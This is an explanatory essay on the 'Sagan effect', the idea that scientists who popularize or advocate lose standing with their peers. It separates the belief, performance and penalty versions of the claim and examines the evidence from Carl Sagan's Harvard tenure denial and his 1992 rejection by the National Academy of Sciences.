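# The Sagan effect: do scientists lose standing among their peers when they popularize or advocate?

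## What the Sagan effect claims

The Sagan effect is the claim that scientists who become visible to the public lose standing among other scientists, who take them to be weaker researchers. A visible scientist here means a working researcher whom the public knows through books, the press, broadcasting or social media. The effect is named after Carl Sagan (1934–1996), an American planetary scientist who helped explain the heat of Venus and the dust storms of Mars. His 1980 television series *Cosmos* reached half a billion viewers in sixty countries, according to Fahy's *Carl Sagan, and the Rise of the ‘Celebrity Scientist’*. Harvard refused him tenure in the 1960s, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences rejected him for membership in a 1992 vote.

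The complaint is older than the term "Sagan effect". A 1990 article in *Physics Today* (American Institute of Physics, 1990) reported that colleagues often viewed visible scientists such as Sagan and the chemist Linus Pauling as "a sort of pollution". In *Darwin-L Message Log 3:3*, the biologist Langdon (1993) told an academic mailing list that someone had coined "saganization" for the credibility that serious scientists sometimes lose when they write heavily for the public. Langdon thought Sagan was to blame for his own loss of credibility because he had strayed from astronomy into poorly formulated ideas about evolution.

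According to *Life cycle of a star* (Marsh, 2019), a study of how Sagan's reputation spread, the phrase "Sagan effect" originated in *Worlds Apart* (Hartz and Chappell, 1997), a report on the distance between science and journalism. Jim Hartz was a television journalist, and Rick Chappell was a space physicist who had been chief scientist at a NASA centre (Newswise, *Gulf between scientists, reporters shortchanges public, study says*, 1998). They drew on some 1,400 researchers and journalists and found that only 11 percent of the scientists professed a great deal of confidence in the press. Suplee, who was mostly unimpressed by the report in the review *Science and the Media*, thought this finding entirely predictable.

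Shermer (2002), in *This View of Science*, a study of the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, wrote that people in science thought a colleague's celebrity was "inversely proportional to the quantity and quality of real science being done", though presumably nobody meant the proportion literally. The neuroscientist Martinez-Conde (2016), in *Has Contemporary Academia Outgrown the Carl Sagan Effect?*, defined the effect more simply as the perception that "popular, visible scientists are worse academics" than colleagues who stay out of public discourse. The atmospheric scientist Shepherd (2024) adopts her wording in *The Case for the Science Popularizer*.

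### Three claims under one name

Both definitions describe what scientists think, but the term is not always used that way. Scientific American's *Scientists Should Speak Out More*, which Martinez-Conde wrote with the neuroscientist Stephen Macknik and the journalist Devin Powell, applies it to professional retaliation, such as the rejection of grant applications. Fahy defines it as a perception among researchers and then concludes that it was false for Sagan, because he produced about 500 publications, or roughly one a month. *Overcoming the Barriers to Greater Public Engagement*, a 2014 article, calls the name "something of a misnomer" on the same grounds. But researchers could have held the perception even if it was mistaken. The publication count is evidence about whether Sagan did less research than his colleagues, and it measures only the quantity of that research.

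The Sagan effect can refer to three separate claims. The belief claim is that scientists think less of visible colleagues. The performance claim is that visible scientists publish less research, or worse research. The penalty claim is that visible scientists lose promotions, grants or honours that equally good but less visible colleagues get. The biologist and academy member Jared Diamond made the belief and penalty claims in *Kinship With The Stars*, an essay he wrote soon after Sagan's death. He wrote that scientists tend to assume a popularizer is "all washed up as a serious scientist", and that popularizers find honours and promotions delayed or even denied. He rejected the performance claim in Sagan's case.

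An invented example shows how independent they are. Hall and Brandt are geologists who joined the same university in the same year. Each has published thirty papers in similar journals, with similar numbers of citations. Hall also presents a television series.

Suppose Hall's colleagues think her work is thinner than Brandt's, but the promotion committee judges the two by their files, finds them equal and promotes both. Then the belief claim is true of Hall and the other two are false. If her colleagues instead rate the two equally, but the committee turns Hall down because the dean considers her television fee reward enough, she is penalized even though nobody thinks less of her research. The performance claim alone is true if filming takes up Hall's summers and her output falls to twenty papers, while her colleagues, who enjoy the series, still consider her Brandt's equal and promote her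 on schedule.

A real department chair took a view close to the dean's. Scientific American recounts that at an annual review, Martinez-Conde's chair complained that her popular writing had overshadowed her "stellar" academic productivity that year. The chair made this complaint despite evidently having no doubts about her output.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. To test the belief claim, a researcher can ask scientists what they think of visible colleagues, but survey answers alone are weak evidence because people may report what they suppose others think or hide their own prejudice. A better test is to show two groups of scientists the same CV, with the television series listed for only one group, and compare the ratings.

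Testing the performance claim requires comparing the publication records of visible and less visible scientists, matched by field and age. If the visible scientists publish less, visibility may have taken time away from their research, or less productive scientists may have sought an audience. If they publish more, journalists may have contacted scientists who were already doing well. Records from before and after a scientist became visible would help distinguish between these explanations.

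The penalty claim is the hardest to test, because the comparison has to hold merit constant. Equal promotion rates conceal a penalty if visible scientists publish more than their colleagues, while a lower rate may be deserved if they publish less. The sample may also be skewed. Diamond argued that young scientists keep quiet until they have tenure because they fear for their careers. If he was right, the visible scientists available to study are mostly those whom colleagues can no longer hurt much, and a study of them could find no penalty even if fear of one had kept everyone else quiet.

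### Popularization and advocacy

Scientists can become visible through popularization or advocacy. Popularization is explaining science to non-specialists. Advocacy is publicly urging a policy or course of action, or warning in order to bring one about.

In *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically*, Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues (2008) studied researchers at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. They conceded that no definition of popularization is entirely satisfactory, because technical literature shades into popular science by degrees. They counted activities aimed at a wide, non-specialist audience, such as public lectures, school talks and newspaper interviews, and let the scientists themselves declare which of their activities qualified.

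Sagan both popularized science and advocated policies. *Cosmos* was mostly popularization, though Marsh cites its last episode as an example of Sagan's political activism. His 1983 article in *Foreign Affairs*, "Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe: some policy implications", was advocacy, part of a campaign to warn political leaders about nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that could follow a nuclear war. Fahy places him among several American scientists of the 1960s and 1970s, including the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who gave up on quietly advising officials and used the mass media to put pressure on policymakers.

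The distinction between popularization and advocacy matters because colleagues can object to them for different reasons. They may think popularization wastes time that belongs to research, an objection that a long list of papers ought to answer. But no number of papers will satisfy a colleague who thinks an advocate's politics have biased her reading of the data, or that her warning is wrong. Evidence that popularizers keep their standing therefore does not necessarily apply to scientists who sound alarms. Under a rule like the one at the CNRS, a newspaper interview about fossils and one demanding a pesticide ban each count as one act of popularization.

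### Peers, the public and the powerful

The Sagan effect concerns scientists' standing among their peers. Scientists who speak in public can lose other things too, and accounts of outspoken researchers often don't separate those losses from lost standing.

Scientific American describes a scientist, under the pseudonym Roger Smith, who published a major discovery in the journal Science, received wide press coverage, and gave a popular TED talk. He was then sanctioned by his peers: his grant applications began to fail, and anonymous reviewers referred to his "overexposed" work. Martinez-Conde describes an anonymous researcher who is very probably the same man. He too had given one TED talk, declined a second, and received what he called "terrible comments" on his grants, 25 of which had failed. She adds that he had earlier faced a sanction from an employer. As a junior faculty member, he left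 a research institute whose director had chided him for talking to the press and, he felt, was blocking his promotion. Both stories rest on his own account. The reviewers' remarks about publicity are fairly direct evidence of what they disliked, but he inferred the director's motive.

A scientist can keep the respect of peers and still lose the trust of part of the public. Diamond named the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins as a popularizer whom colleagues tolerate comparatively well, yet some religious audiences distrust what Dawkins says about evolution because of his views on God. Peer standing and public trust may also be linked. In *How stupid has science been?*, the bioethicist Caplan (2025) blames scientists in good part for the public's reluctance to defend them against attacks by the US government, arguing, among other things, that American science has disparaged public communication.

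Governments and industries have also attacked scientists who challenged them. *Values and vendettas* reports that when researchers in Mexico contested decisions by Conacyt, the federal science agency, the agency responded with severe political attacks on academics it considered out of line with the interests of "the people". After the biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* in 1962, pesticide manufacturers ran a publicity campaign against her.

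Such treatment can do far more damage than colleagues' disdain, but it is weak evidence for the Sagan effect. When a ministry attacks a scientist for issuing a warning, her colleagues may think more highly of her. A company may dismiss a researcher for embarrassing it even if it considers her an excellent scientist. Institute directors and department chairs are harder to classify because they are both employers and fellow scientists.

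### Putting a number on a research record

Studies that compare visible scientists with others, or that look for pairs with equal records, need some measure of research. The simplest is a count of papers, which shows how much someone publishes but not whether the work matters. Total citations, the number of times other papers refer to a scientist's work, come closer to measuring influence, but one or two famous papers with many co-authors can account for most of the total.

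The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed a compromise in 2005. The h-index, as Hirsch, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, defined it, is the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. To find it, list the papers from most to least cited and go down the list for as long as each paper's citations are at least equal to its position. Here are two invented chemists with seven papers each:

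| | Younger chemist | Older chemist |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of each paper | 50, 18, 9, 6, 5, 3, 0 | 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 |
| Total citations | 91 | 63 |
| h-index | 5 | 6 |
| Years since first paper | 5 | 12 |
| h per career year | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The younger chemist's fifth paper has five citations and the sixth has only three, so the count stops at 5. The older chemist has fewer citations in total, but they are spread evenly across papers, so the count reaches 6.

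The last row is there because the h-index grows with age. Suppose a scientist publishes two papers a year and each gains two citations in every later year. After twenty years, the twenty papers from the first ten years have at least twenty citations each, and the h-index is 20. After thirty years it is 30. In Hirsch's simplest model, a scientist who publishes p papers a year, each gaining c citations a year, has an h-index of h = cn/(1 + c/p) after n years, so h grows linearly with time. Dividing h by the length of the career therefore gives a ratio that stays roughly constant as long as the scientist's publication and citation rates do. Among physicists, Hirsch took a ratio of about 1 to mark a successful scientist and about 2 an outstanding one. He also suggested, with large error bars, that an h-index of 10 to 12 was typical for tenure at a major American research university and 45 or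 more for membership of the National Academy of Sciences.

These numbers are poor measures of quality, and some of the best evidence comes from Hirsch himself. Of the recent physics Nobel laureates whose records he could trace, 49 percent had an h-index below 1 per career year, his threshold for a successful scientist. He attributed this to prizes arriving long after the winners' most productive years. Scores also vary widely by field. The highest h-index he found was 110 in physics and 191 in the life sciences. The index gives low scores to scientists with a few superb papers and high scores to those on many large teams. The problem of large teams has grown. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, analysed millions of articles in four fields and found that the h-index tracks scientific awards much less closely than it used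 to, a decline they associate with changing patterns of authorship. Dividing the credit for each citation among a paper's authors partly restored the correlation. Dividing the h-index by career length doesn't fully correct for age, since Jensen and colleagues report that the average result at the CNRS falls as scientists get older. The review *The h-index* (2021) objects above all to using the number on its own, comparing disciplines with it, or taking it at face value as a judgment of someone's work.

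Publicity may itself bring citations. If other geologists cite Hall's paper because they saw it in a newspaper, her h-index rises without her research getting any better. A study might then pair her with a colleague who reached the same h-index without publicity. If the colleague wins the promotion, the study will record a penalty for visibility, when the committee may only have judged correctly that the colleague's research was better. Jensen and colleagues raise a related possibility, that people who are good at selling their work to journalists may also be good at selling it to the colleagues who referee and cite papers.

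## Why colleagues might mark down a visible scientist

Diamond found the hostility to popularizers paradoxical because scientists have good reasons to want the public to understand their work, including self-interest, since legislators and foundations pay for their salaries and grants. He offered three explanations: popular writing breaks the rules of writing that scientists learn, scientists envy the attention it brings, and they assume that anyone who does it can no longer do research. Other writers attribute the hostility to the research time that visible scientists give up, their politics, or public claims that go beyond the evidence.

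Several of these explanations can apply to the same scientist. According to Marsh, people discussed Sagan for his skill as a popularizer, his perceived arrogance, his political activism and the disputed merit of his research, so we can't tell from his case alone which of them hurt his standing most. But each explanation implies something different about which scientists lose standing, with whom, and what would restore it.

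### Time taken from research

The simplest complaint is that publicity takes time away from research. For *The Ambivalence of Visible Scientists*, the sociologist Rödder (2012) interviewed 55 researchers from the human genome projects in four countries. The projects had raced each other to sequence human DNA under heavy press coverage. One researcher said that people who communicate a lot must spend less time in the lab, "and therefore you can't be a good scientist". Scientific American traces this attitude to the old ideal of the single-minded researcher, such as Isaac Newton, who never married. Many graduate advisers still expect such devotion, and even a hobby can count against a scientist.

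The physicist Sean Carroll, whose university refused him tenure, later warned other scientists against pastimes that resemble academic work. According to AbiGhannam and Dudo (2022), in *Understanding high-achieving publicly engaged scientists' commitment to engage*, Carroll thought academics admired skydiving and cooking but regarded popular writing or a side business as time that should have gone to real science. A weekend of skydiving takes as many hours from research as a weekend spent on a magazine article, so if Carroll was right, colleagues must be objecting to more than the lost time.

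If colleagues objected only to the time that outreach takes, the size of the audience wouldn't matter. A geologist who visited a school every week would lose more standing than one who gave a single TED talk to millions. And the colleagues of Hall, the invented geologist whose record equals Brandt's, would have no reason to object to her television series.

### Inferring weakness from visibility

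According to *Overcoming the Barriers to Greater Public Engagement*, cynical peers believe either that visible scientists publish less because of their outside activities or that they take up those activities because their academic performance is below par. Under the second belief, which is Diamond's "washed up" assumption, appearing on television is a sign of poor research rather than its cause. A 2006 Royal Society report, quoted by AbiGhannam and Dudo, recorded the belief that public engagement is for people "not good enough for an academic career". The roboticist Dennis Hong told Scientific American that he enjoys his fame in South Korea but does no outreach in the United States, where academics who constantly saw him on television would conclude that he was "not a true researcher".

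Colleagues can reach this conclusion without any malice. Suppose that half of all researchers are strong and half are weak, and that peers believe 20 percent of the strong ones and 40 percent of the weak ones popularize. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a popularizer is strong:

P(strong | popularizes) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3

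Among 1,000 researchers, 100 strong ones and 200 weak ones would popularize. A colleague who knows only that Hall has a television series should therefore lower the probability that she is strong from one half to one third. The same colleague should raise the probability that Brandt is strong from one half to 57 percent, because 400 of the 700 researchers who don't popularize are strong.

This inference depends on how common peers believe popularizing is among strong and weak researchers. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and peers have the rates reversed, so that 40 percent of strong researchers popularize and 20 percent of weak ones do. A popularizer would then have a two-thirds chance of being strong. Only publication records can settle which group actually popularizes more.

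The inference also matters less to people who know the scientist's work. In this example, learning that a scientist popularizes halves the odds that she is strong. For a stranger, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2, or from 50 percent to 33 percent. For a specialist who has read Hall's papers and is 95 percent sure that she is strong, the odds fall from 19:1 to 9.5:1, which is still about 90 percent. So if peers mark scientists down by inference, young and little-known scientists should lose the most, and the harshest judges should be people outside the speciality who haven't read the papers.

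Some advice from famous popularizers is consistent with this. Psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote the best-selling *Thinking, Fast and Slow* long after he had made his name, told Scientific American that an assistant professor who writes books for a general audience probably won't get tenure "because you're not serious". But he also said that fame should come from scientific publications, an objection of principle that would apply even to an assistant professor whom everyone knew to be brilliant.

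The belief that weak researchers popularize more often than strong ones can be self-fulfilling. Suppose 40 percent of each group would like to popularize, but half of the strong researchers who would like to keep quiet instead, because they fear that being thought weak would harm their promising careers. Then 20 percent of strong researchers and 40 percent of weak ones popularize, as peers believed. Diamond described a similar pattern with age, in which young scientists keep quiet until they have tenure, so most popularizers are older, and colleagues take this as a sign that popularizers have finished with research.

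### How selection can create the stereotype

Peers might also believe that popularizers are weaker researchers when there is no difference. Few scientists have counted how many strong and weak researchers popularize, so most generalize from the names they know, which are an unusual sample.

Take 1,000 scientists, of whom 100 are strong researchers and 100 are telegenic. The two traits are independent, so 10 scientists have both. Anyone who has either trait becomes known, the strong ones through their papers and the telegenic ones through television:

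| | Strong | Not strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegenic, known | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Not telegenic, known | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Not telegenic, unknown | 0 | 810 | 810 |

Ten of the 100 telegenic scientists are strong, and so are 90 of the 900 others, so the rate is 10 percent in both groups. Among the 190 known scientists, though, only 10 of the 100 telegenic ones are strong, while all 90 of the others are, so a talent for television looks like a mark of poor research. This comparison is misleading because it leaves out the 810 scientists who are neither strong nor telegenic, and whom nobody has heard of. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

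The example assumes that television takes anyone who looks good on it, however poor their research, which may be too pessimistic. In the early 1970s Rae Goodell, then a doctoral student in communication at Stanford, asked 24 people, mostly science writers, to name the most visible scientists in America. She studied the resulting 39 and conducted 95 interviews. *Physics Today*'s *Standing in the limelight* (1975) reported that most of her subjects had established themselves firmly in science before they entered public life. In her later book *The Visible Scientists*, she described them as typically relevant, controversial, articulate and colourful, with a good scientific reputation. If journalists chose only strong researchers, the 90 weak telegenic scientists would stay unknown and the stereotype would have no examples to support it. Its strength depends on how many weak researchers get on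 television. It should also fade when people compare visible scientists with a complete staff list rather than with other famous names.

### Popular style

Diamond thought it "inflames" scientists to see a colleague get away with writing in a style they have spent years training themselves to avoid. Scientists learn to use technical terms, add every qualification, avoid vivid language, leave themselves out and give exhaustive credit to colleagues. A popular magazine would reject an article written like that because it wants short, vivid prose in the first person.

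Each of these rules has a moral reason behind it. Vivid language suggests the writer wants to persuade with slick words rather than sound arguments, the first person suggests vanity, and missing credits suggest the writer is taking credit for other people's work. The last suspicion came up in Rödder's interviews, where a junior member of a consortium of seven laboratories and institutions complained that press coverage of its coordinator hadn't mentioned the consortium. She found this understandable but incorrect.

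Popular statements are also easy to attack. Scientific American's *The Perils of Public Outreach*, an opinion piece, points out that an academic article can take years to write, while an interview is often a few minutes of improvisation on a complex issue. Scientists learn to look for faults in an argument, and they will find plenty in an interview if they read it as they would an article.

Scientists can lose their colleagues' respect for showy behaviour even when there is no public audience. Garfield (1987), in *Is There Room in Science for Self-Promotion?*, wrote that scientists often deride peers who promote their own research flamboyantly at conferences, even those who are obviously brilliant or "festooned with medals". Time lost from research would not explain that derision, nor would an inference that the scientist's work is weak. Garfield's account is one observer's impression, but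 it suggests a test. If colleagues object to style, a scientist who lectures drily on television should lose no standing, while a flamboyant one should lose standing even without media exposure.

Diamond proposed that scientists' tolerance of popularizers depends on the field, the popularizer's persona and the audience. He thought that evolutionary biology, medical science and molecular biology accept or even admire popularizers, such as Stephen Jay Gould and the physician Lewis Thomas, while chemistry, mathematics and astronomy tolerate them poorly. He also thought that popularizers who project their own personality fare worse than those who, like Dawkins, concentrate on the discoveries. And he thought that addressing the whole public draws more criticism than writing mainly for university students, as the physicist Richard Feynman did. The contrast over personality is what we'd expect if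 scientists dislike a breach of their impersonal style. But Diamond's example of the less tolerated popularizer is Sagan in all three cases. Sagan was an astronomer with a strong persona and a mass audience, so his case can't show which of the three was to blame.

### Envy, or control over reputations

Sagan gave the best-known account of envy as a motive. As Diamond quotes him, a scientist who devotes his life to the fine details of the molybdenum atom, and whose work only three other experts in the world read, is naturally jealous when reporters hang on Sagan's latest pronouncement about extraterrestrial life. Many of the popularizers who talked to Scientific American also suspected jealousy. The primatologist Frans de Waal added that he usually hears of colleagues' complaints indirectly, from friends. All this testimony comes from the people who would be envied. Few scientists are likely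 to admit voting against a colleague out of jealousy, and a scientist who voted that way might well cite thin research instead.

Rödder's interviewees also attributed their unease to jealousy, and one explained that everybody wants to be equal with their colleagues. Rödder thought this explanation too weak. Scientists mostly accept steep inequalities of recognition because they believe their peers award it for scientific merit. A television audience can't judge the research and gives fame for presentation. In her view, scientists are protecting their control over who gets a scientific reputation. In *They never appear on TV*, Rödder, Guenther and Joubert (2025) describe academic reputation and media prominence as two forms of social capital that compete as soon as a scientist becomes publicly visible.

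Her argument doesn't rule out envy, since people may well envy a prizewinner whose prize they consider fair. But the two explanations predict different reactions. An envious scientist should resent a colleague's fame however it was gained, and most of all in a close rival with a similar record. A scientist guarding the reward system should object only to fame that has no basis in research, and just as strongly if she has a Nobel Prize herself.

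Rödder's evidence mostly favours her own view. She found the tension at every level of the hierarchy, among reputable and less reputable researchers. Her interviewees also accepted a colleague's visibility under certain conditions, and all agreed that it had to rest on sound scientific work. One had no objection to a scientist appearing on Oprah Winfrey's talk show, despite its huge audience, because the scientist had written "a very respectable scientific paper". Two other conditions were more controversial: that the scientist spoke as the holder of an institutional position, such as head of an institute, and that the journalist had made the first approach. Colleagues who envied the attention would hardly stop because the journalist had made the first approach. However, the interviewees were talking to a sociologist and may have given her their more respectable reasons.

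### Politics and policy

Goodell's visible scientists mostly talked about policy rather than science, and according to Physics Today they did so from "personal conscience, not group consensus". Some of their colleagues were bound to disagree. A physicist who supports nuclear power may think less of one who campaigns against it, and may also begin to doubt her research.

Other colleagues object to advocacy even when they share the cause. Armstrong and Adamson (2021) explain in *The role of gender in peer-group perceptions of climate scientists' media statements* that scientists earn credibility with one another by being objective and level-headed. Advocating, by contrast, involves a judgement about how the world should be. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes the worry that a scientist who advocates will make her own community question whether she can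 produce objective knowledge. According to *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, defenders of activism reply that science can't be free of values anyway, and that scientists signal how urgent the problem is when they protest.

An experiment could distinguish disagreement with a scientist's position from an objection to advocacy itself. Researchers would show physicists the same CV, telling some that the scientist campaigns for nuclear power and others that the scientist campaigns against it. If physicists object to the position, each campaigner should lose standing with opponents and perhaps gain some with allies. If they object to advocacy itself, both campaigners should lose standing with everybody. Under either explanation, a scientist who only presents a television series about fossils should not lose standing.

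### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Visible scientists sometimes deserve to lose standing. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, whom Garfield quotes, argued that a scientist who seeks recognition from the lay public first violates organized scepticism, the norm that qualified peers should examine a claim before anyone accepts it. Some journals have enforced a version of this norm. In 1960 *Physical Review Letters* warned physicists that it would turn down a paper if newspapers had already carried its main findings. The *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Ingelfinger Rule, named after its editor Franz Ingelfinger, bars articles whose substance the press has already reported.

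Rödder's genome researchers would not accept scientific claims made in public before peer review, and they were stricter about this than about anything else. They regarded self-promotion as a human failing, for which someone might lose personal respect but not scientific recognition. One thought a press release about winning a $2.5 million grant was fine, because it didn't predict any science. Their own field had not always followed the rule. The genome projects announced their draft sequences in June 2000, well before they published them in *Science* and *Nature* in 2001.

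Scientists take a similar risk when they make claims outside their expertise. Marsh notes that Sagan was the only scientist in Goodell's book who popularized subjects beyond his professional experience. Neurologists criticized *The Dragons of Eden*, his 1977 book on the evolution of human intelligence, for siding with a contentious model of the brain.

A colleague may think less of a scientist who announces a cancer cure after a test on six mice because the announcement suggests poor judgement. She would still respect an equally famous researcher who was more careful. If this explanation is right, scientists should lose standing in proportion to their unsupported claims rather than their fame. The harshest critics should be experts on the subject, whereas if colleagues judged scientists by visibility alone, the harshest would be outsiders. A scientist should also recover her standing if later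 evidence proves her right.

Warnings are harder to judge this way, because a warning is only useful if it comes before the evidence is complete. Colleagues may disagree about whether it went too far, and their politics may influence their judgment. Later events don't always settle the matter either, because when a scientist correctly warns of a 10 percent risk, there is still a 90 percent chance that nothing will happen.

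## Carl Sagan at Harvard and the National Academy of Sciences

Sagan became the standard example of the effect after Harvard refused him tenure in 1967 and members of the National Academy of Sciences voted down his election in 1992. In 1999 the science writers Keay Davidson and William Poundstone each published a biography of him. Shermer reports that both interviewed insiders and stated unequivocally that both rejections were a direct result of the Sagan effect. This is hard to believe about Harvard, because Sagan wasn't famous yet. It is more plausible about the academy, but the members debated in secret, and some had other reasons to vote against him.

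### Harvard

Sagan joined Harvard's astronomy faculty as an assistant professor in 1963. In *Carl Sagan*, a memoir published by the National Academy of Sciences, David Morrison (2014) calls Sagan a polarizing influence there. Morrison, a planetary scientist who earned his doctorate under Sagan, writes as an admirer. Most students liked Sagan, as did the members of the public who came to his "Planets are Places" lectures, but many of the astronomers did not. Harvard told him he wouldn't get tenure, and he moved to Cornell in 1968.

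He had done a little popularizing by then. Morrison (2007), in *Man for the Cosmos*, lists a 1966 book about extraterrestrial life, written with the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii, an upbeat article in *National Geographic* the following year, and a few brief television appearances. The 1966 book sold 25,000 copies in hardback. His first major book for general readers, *The Cosmic Connection*, came out in 1973, and in November of that year he made the first of 26 appearances on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show*. *Cosmos* followed in 1980. So the fame that people now associate with him can't have been what the Harvard astronomers held against him.

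They may have objected to the career he seemed likely to pursue. Some colleagues could already see that he wanted a broader role than a researcher's, and they disliked what they saw as self-promotion and pandering to the public. Morrison wrote in 2007 that this concern "probably contributed" to the refusal. Morrison's earlier essay, *Carl Sagan*, from about 2000, has the same sentence without "probably".

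His choice of subject would have counted against him even if he had never given a public lecture. Many astronomers of the 1960s thought the study of planets was barely respectable science and exobiology, the study of possible life beyond Earth, was not respectable at all. Sagan worked on both, and early in his career biologists encouraged him more than astronomers did. One of them, the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, often defended him from people who thought he was wild. Lederberg also gave a reason for Sagan's reputation as not "solid" that a tenure committee could reasonably care about. Shermer quotes him in Skeptic's *The Measure of a Life* as saying that Sagan moved between topics and never built a body of work on one of them.

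Cornell, meanwhile, was looking for professors who might become stars, and it gave Sagan an endowed chair and a laboratory to direct. The qualities that seem to have hurt him at Harvard helped him at Cornell within a year or so, and he stayed there until he died. Harvard's refusal to give him tenure is therefore poor evidence that scientists are penalized for popularizing, because he had little public visibility at the time, there were other objections to him, and lasting damage to his career is hard to find.

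Cornell offers a better example of hostile colleagues. Sagan moved to Los Angeles in the late 1970s to make *Cosmos*. His classes stopped, and several graduate students who had come to Cornell to work with him had to choose other advisers. Colleagues complained, and there was an effort to force his laboratory out of the space science building. They were reacting to his television career but also to his absence, and would have had much the same grievance if he had been away that long for any other reason.

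### How good was the research?

Whether the academy penalized Sagan for his visibility depends a great deal on how good his research was.

His best early work was on Venus. In 1956 astronomers discovered that the planet gave off strong microwaves. These came either from a very hot surface or from the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. Many scientists thought that a surface at nearly 700 kelvin was physically impossible. In his doctoral thesis, Sagan explained that carbon dioxide and water vapour in a thick atmosphere could make the surface that hot by trapping the planet's heat, as a greenhouse does. He then helped confirm the high temperature as an investigator on Mariner 2, the first interplanetary spacecraft. Over the next decade he refined the models with James Pollack, a former student, in papers that Morrison considers definitive.

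Sagan and Pollack also studied Mars, where parts of the surface seemed to darken with the seasons. This "wave of darkening" was the main evidence for life on the planet. They proposed that seasonal winds were moving dust around, and observations from the Mariner 9 and Viking spacecraft later confirmed this. Sagan badly wanted there to be life on Mars, so he deserves credit for helping to refute the best argument for it.

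Sagan was a productive scientist by even the lowest count of his publications. Morrison gives more than 300 papers, or about ten a year. The obituary *Carl Sagan (1934–1996)* (1997) gives more than 400, and *Carl Sagan Made Contact With Us*, a Los Angeles Times column from the same year, gives more than 600. Shermer counted 500 from Sagan's own CV. The totals may differ because the writers treated conference abstracts, book chapters and technical reports differently.

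Shermer's count, based on Sagan's 265-page CV, is the most detailed. Sagan's output dipped in the late 1970s, while he was making *Cosmos* and then going through a messy divorce. But from 1983 until his death in 1996, years of constant media exposure, he published more than one scientific paper a month. If popularization had permanently cut into his research time, his output should have stayed low. Shermer also counted 67 papers by Sagan in *Science* and *Nature*, the two most prestigious general journals, compared with 45 articles of all kinds by Stephen Jay Gould over the same period.

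Shermer could find no figures for the average member of the academy, so he compared Sagan with four eminent scientists instead: Gould, Jared Diamond and the biologists Ernst Mayr and E. O. Wilson. He concluded that Sagan "stands toe to toe with these giants of science" in both quality and quantity. The counts support the claim about quantity, but all four worked on evolution or natural history, where people publish differently from planetary scientists. Gould's total includes 288 magazine columns, and 120 of Diamond's 128 pieces in *Nature* appeared in its news and views pages.

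A count of papers also doesn't show how much of each one was Sagan's own work. Morrison describes him as an "idea person", a master of intuitive arguments and rough calculations who usually left the details to others. Most of his papers were collaborations, many with students, and most had somebody else as lead author. Morrison presents this as generosity, since Sagan cared about giving young scientists their due. A sceptical academy member could conclude instead that the students had done the work. When Shermer asked about Sagan's strengths and weaknesses, Poundstone praised his almost phenomenal ability to see connections in raw data that nobody else saw, but thought he lacked follow-through and had no patience for experiments or difficult mathematics. Splitting the credit for each paper among its authors would reduce Sagan's total by more than that of someone who mostly wrote alone.

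In the essay from about 2000, Morrison wrote that most colleagues considered Sagan's research record "adequate if not compelling". By 2007 he was writing that most considered it "more than adequate", and he cited Shermer's count in support. Morrison was an admiring former student who thought the academy had treated Sagan badly, so his earlier wording suggests that some members could honestly have thought the research fell short. Sagan was probably a borderline candidate on research alone. That was far from unusual, since membership also depends on public service, where candidates work and whom they know. Morrison thought that Sagan's journal editing, his advice to government and his contributions to public understanding should have ensured his election.

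### The 1992 vote

In those years the academy elected up to 60 Americans annually. In a 1987 news report, *A Look Inside NAS Election Process*, Mervis described how the academy divided science into five classes, gave each a confidential share of the places, and screened candidates repeatedly until a consensus emerged.

Sagan got through nearly all of the academy's election process. His chief advocate was Stanley Miller, a chemist whose experiments on the origin of life were the basis for some of Sagan's own laboratory work. According to Diamond, Sagan passed the initial screening and appeared on the long ballot that the academy mailed to its members. He was among the 60 candidates with the most votes, whom the annual meeting usually accepts without further discussion.

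This time somebody challenged Sagan's election from the floor. Under the academy's rules, a challenged candidate is dropped unless at least two-thirds of the members present and voting support him. After a heated debate, more than a third voted against Sagan. Morrison adds that Sagan barely got 50 percent. He also says members blackballed Sagan in the first round of voting, which is hard to reconcile with Diamond's account, in which Sagan won the mail ballot and met opposition only at the meeting.

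Such rejections were very rare. The academy had elected more than a thousand scientists over the previous two decades, and Diamond could remember only one other candidate whom the meeting had rejected. He remembered few who had even faced a challenge.

Academy members are supposed to keep election matters secret, but some were so outraged that they told the press. Diamond, a member who missed that meeting, based his account on newspaper reports and didn't know who the leakers were. Davidson had a source closer to the events, a letter in which the biologist Lynn Margulis, an academy member and Sagan's first wife, described the proceedings in detail. According to a Tucson Weekly review of Davidson's book, several vehement attacks on Sagan's career swayed the members, and Margulis attributed the attacks to jealousy. She had no obvious reason to flatter Sagan, having once called their marriage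 "a torture chamber shared with children", but she could report the critics' words much more reliably than their motives.

The accounts of the vote are biased. The people who broke the secrecy did so because they were angry at the result, and most of those who have written about the vote since were Sagan's friends, students or admirers. His opponents had won and had promised not to talk about it.

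### What the opponents had against him

Diamond reports that much of the opposition at the meeting was about procedure or Sagan's supposedly deficient research. He accepts that some opponents sincerely thought little of the research, but argues that this can't have been the real obstacle, because the members had already judged the research good enough when they voted by mail. His argument is reasonable but has a gap. A candidate needs many supporters to be among the top 60 on a long ballot, but he doesn't need two-thirds of the voters. Many of those voters also worked in distant fields and had presumably never read a paper about Venus. Sagan's was probably the one name on the ballot that every member recognised, so his fame may have helped him in the mail vote before it hurt him at the meeting.

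The physicist and novelist Benford gives the most specific account of who opposed Sagan in *Popular & Pilloried*. He writes that the academy's astronomers voted for Sagan and that the negative votes came from other divisions, notably the particle physicists. Some said these physicists disliked his public persona. They complained that he was arrogant, an egomaniac, and not really up to the academy's standard. After Sagan's death, a well-known particle physicist told Benford that a second vote would have gone the same way.

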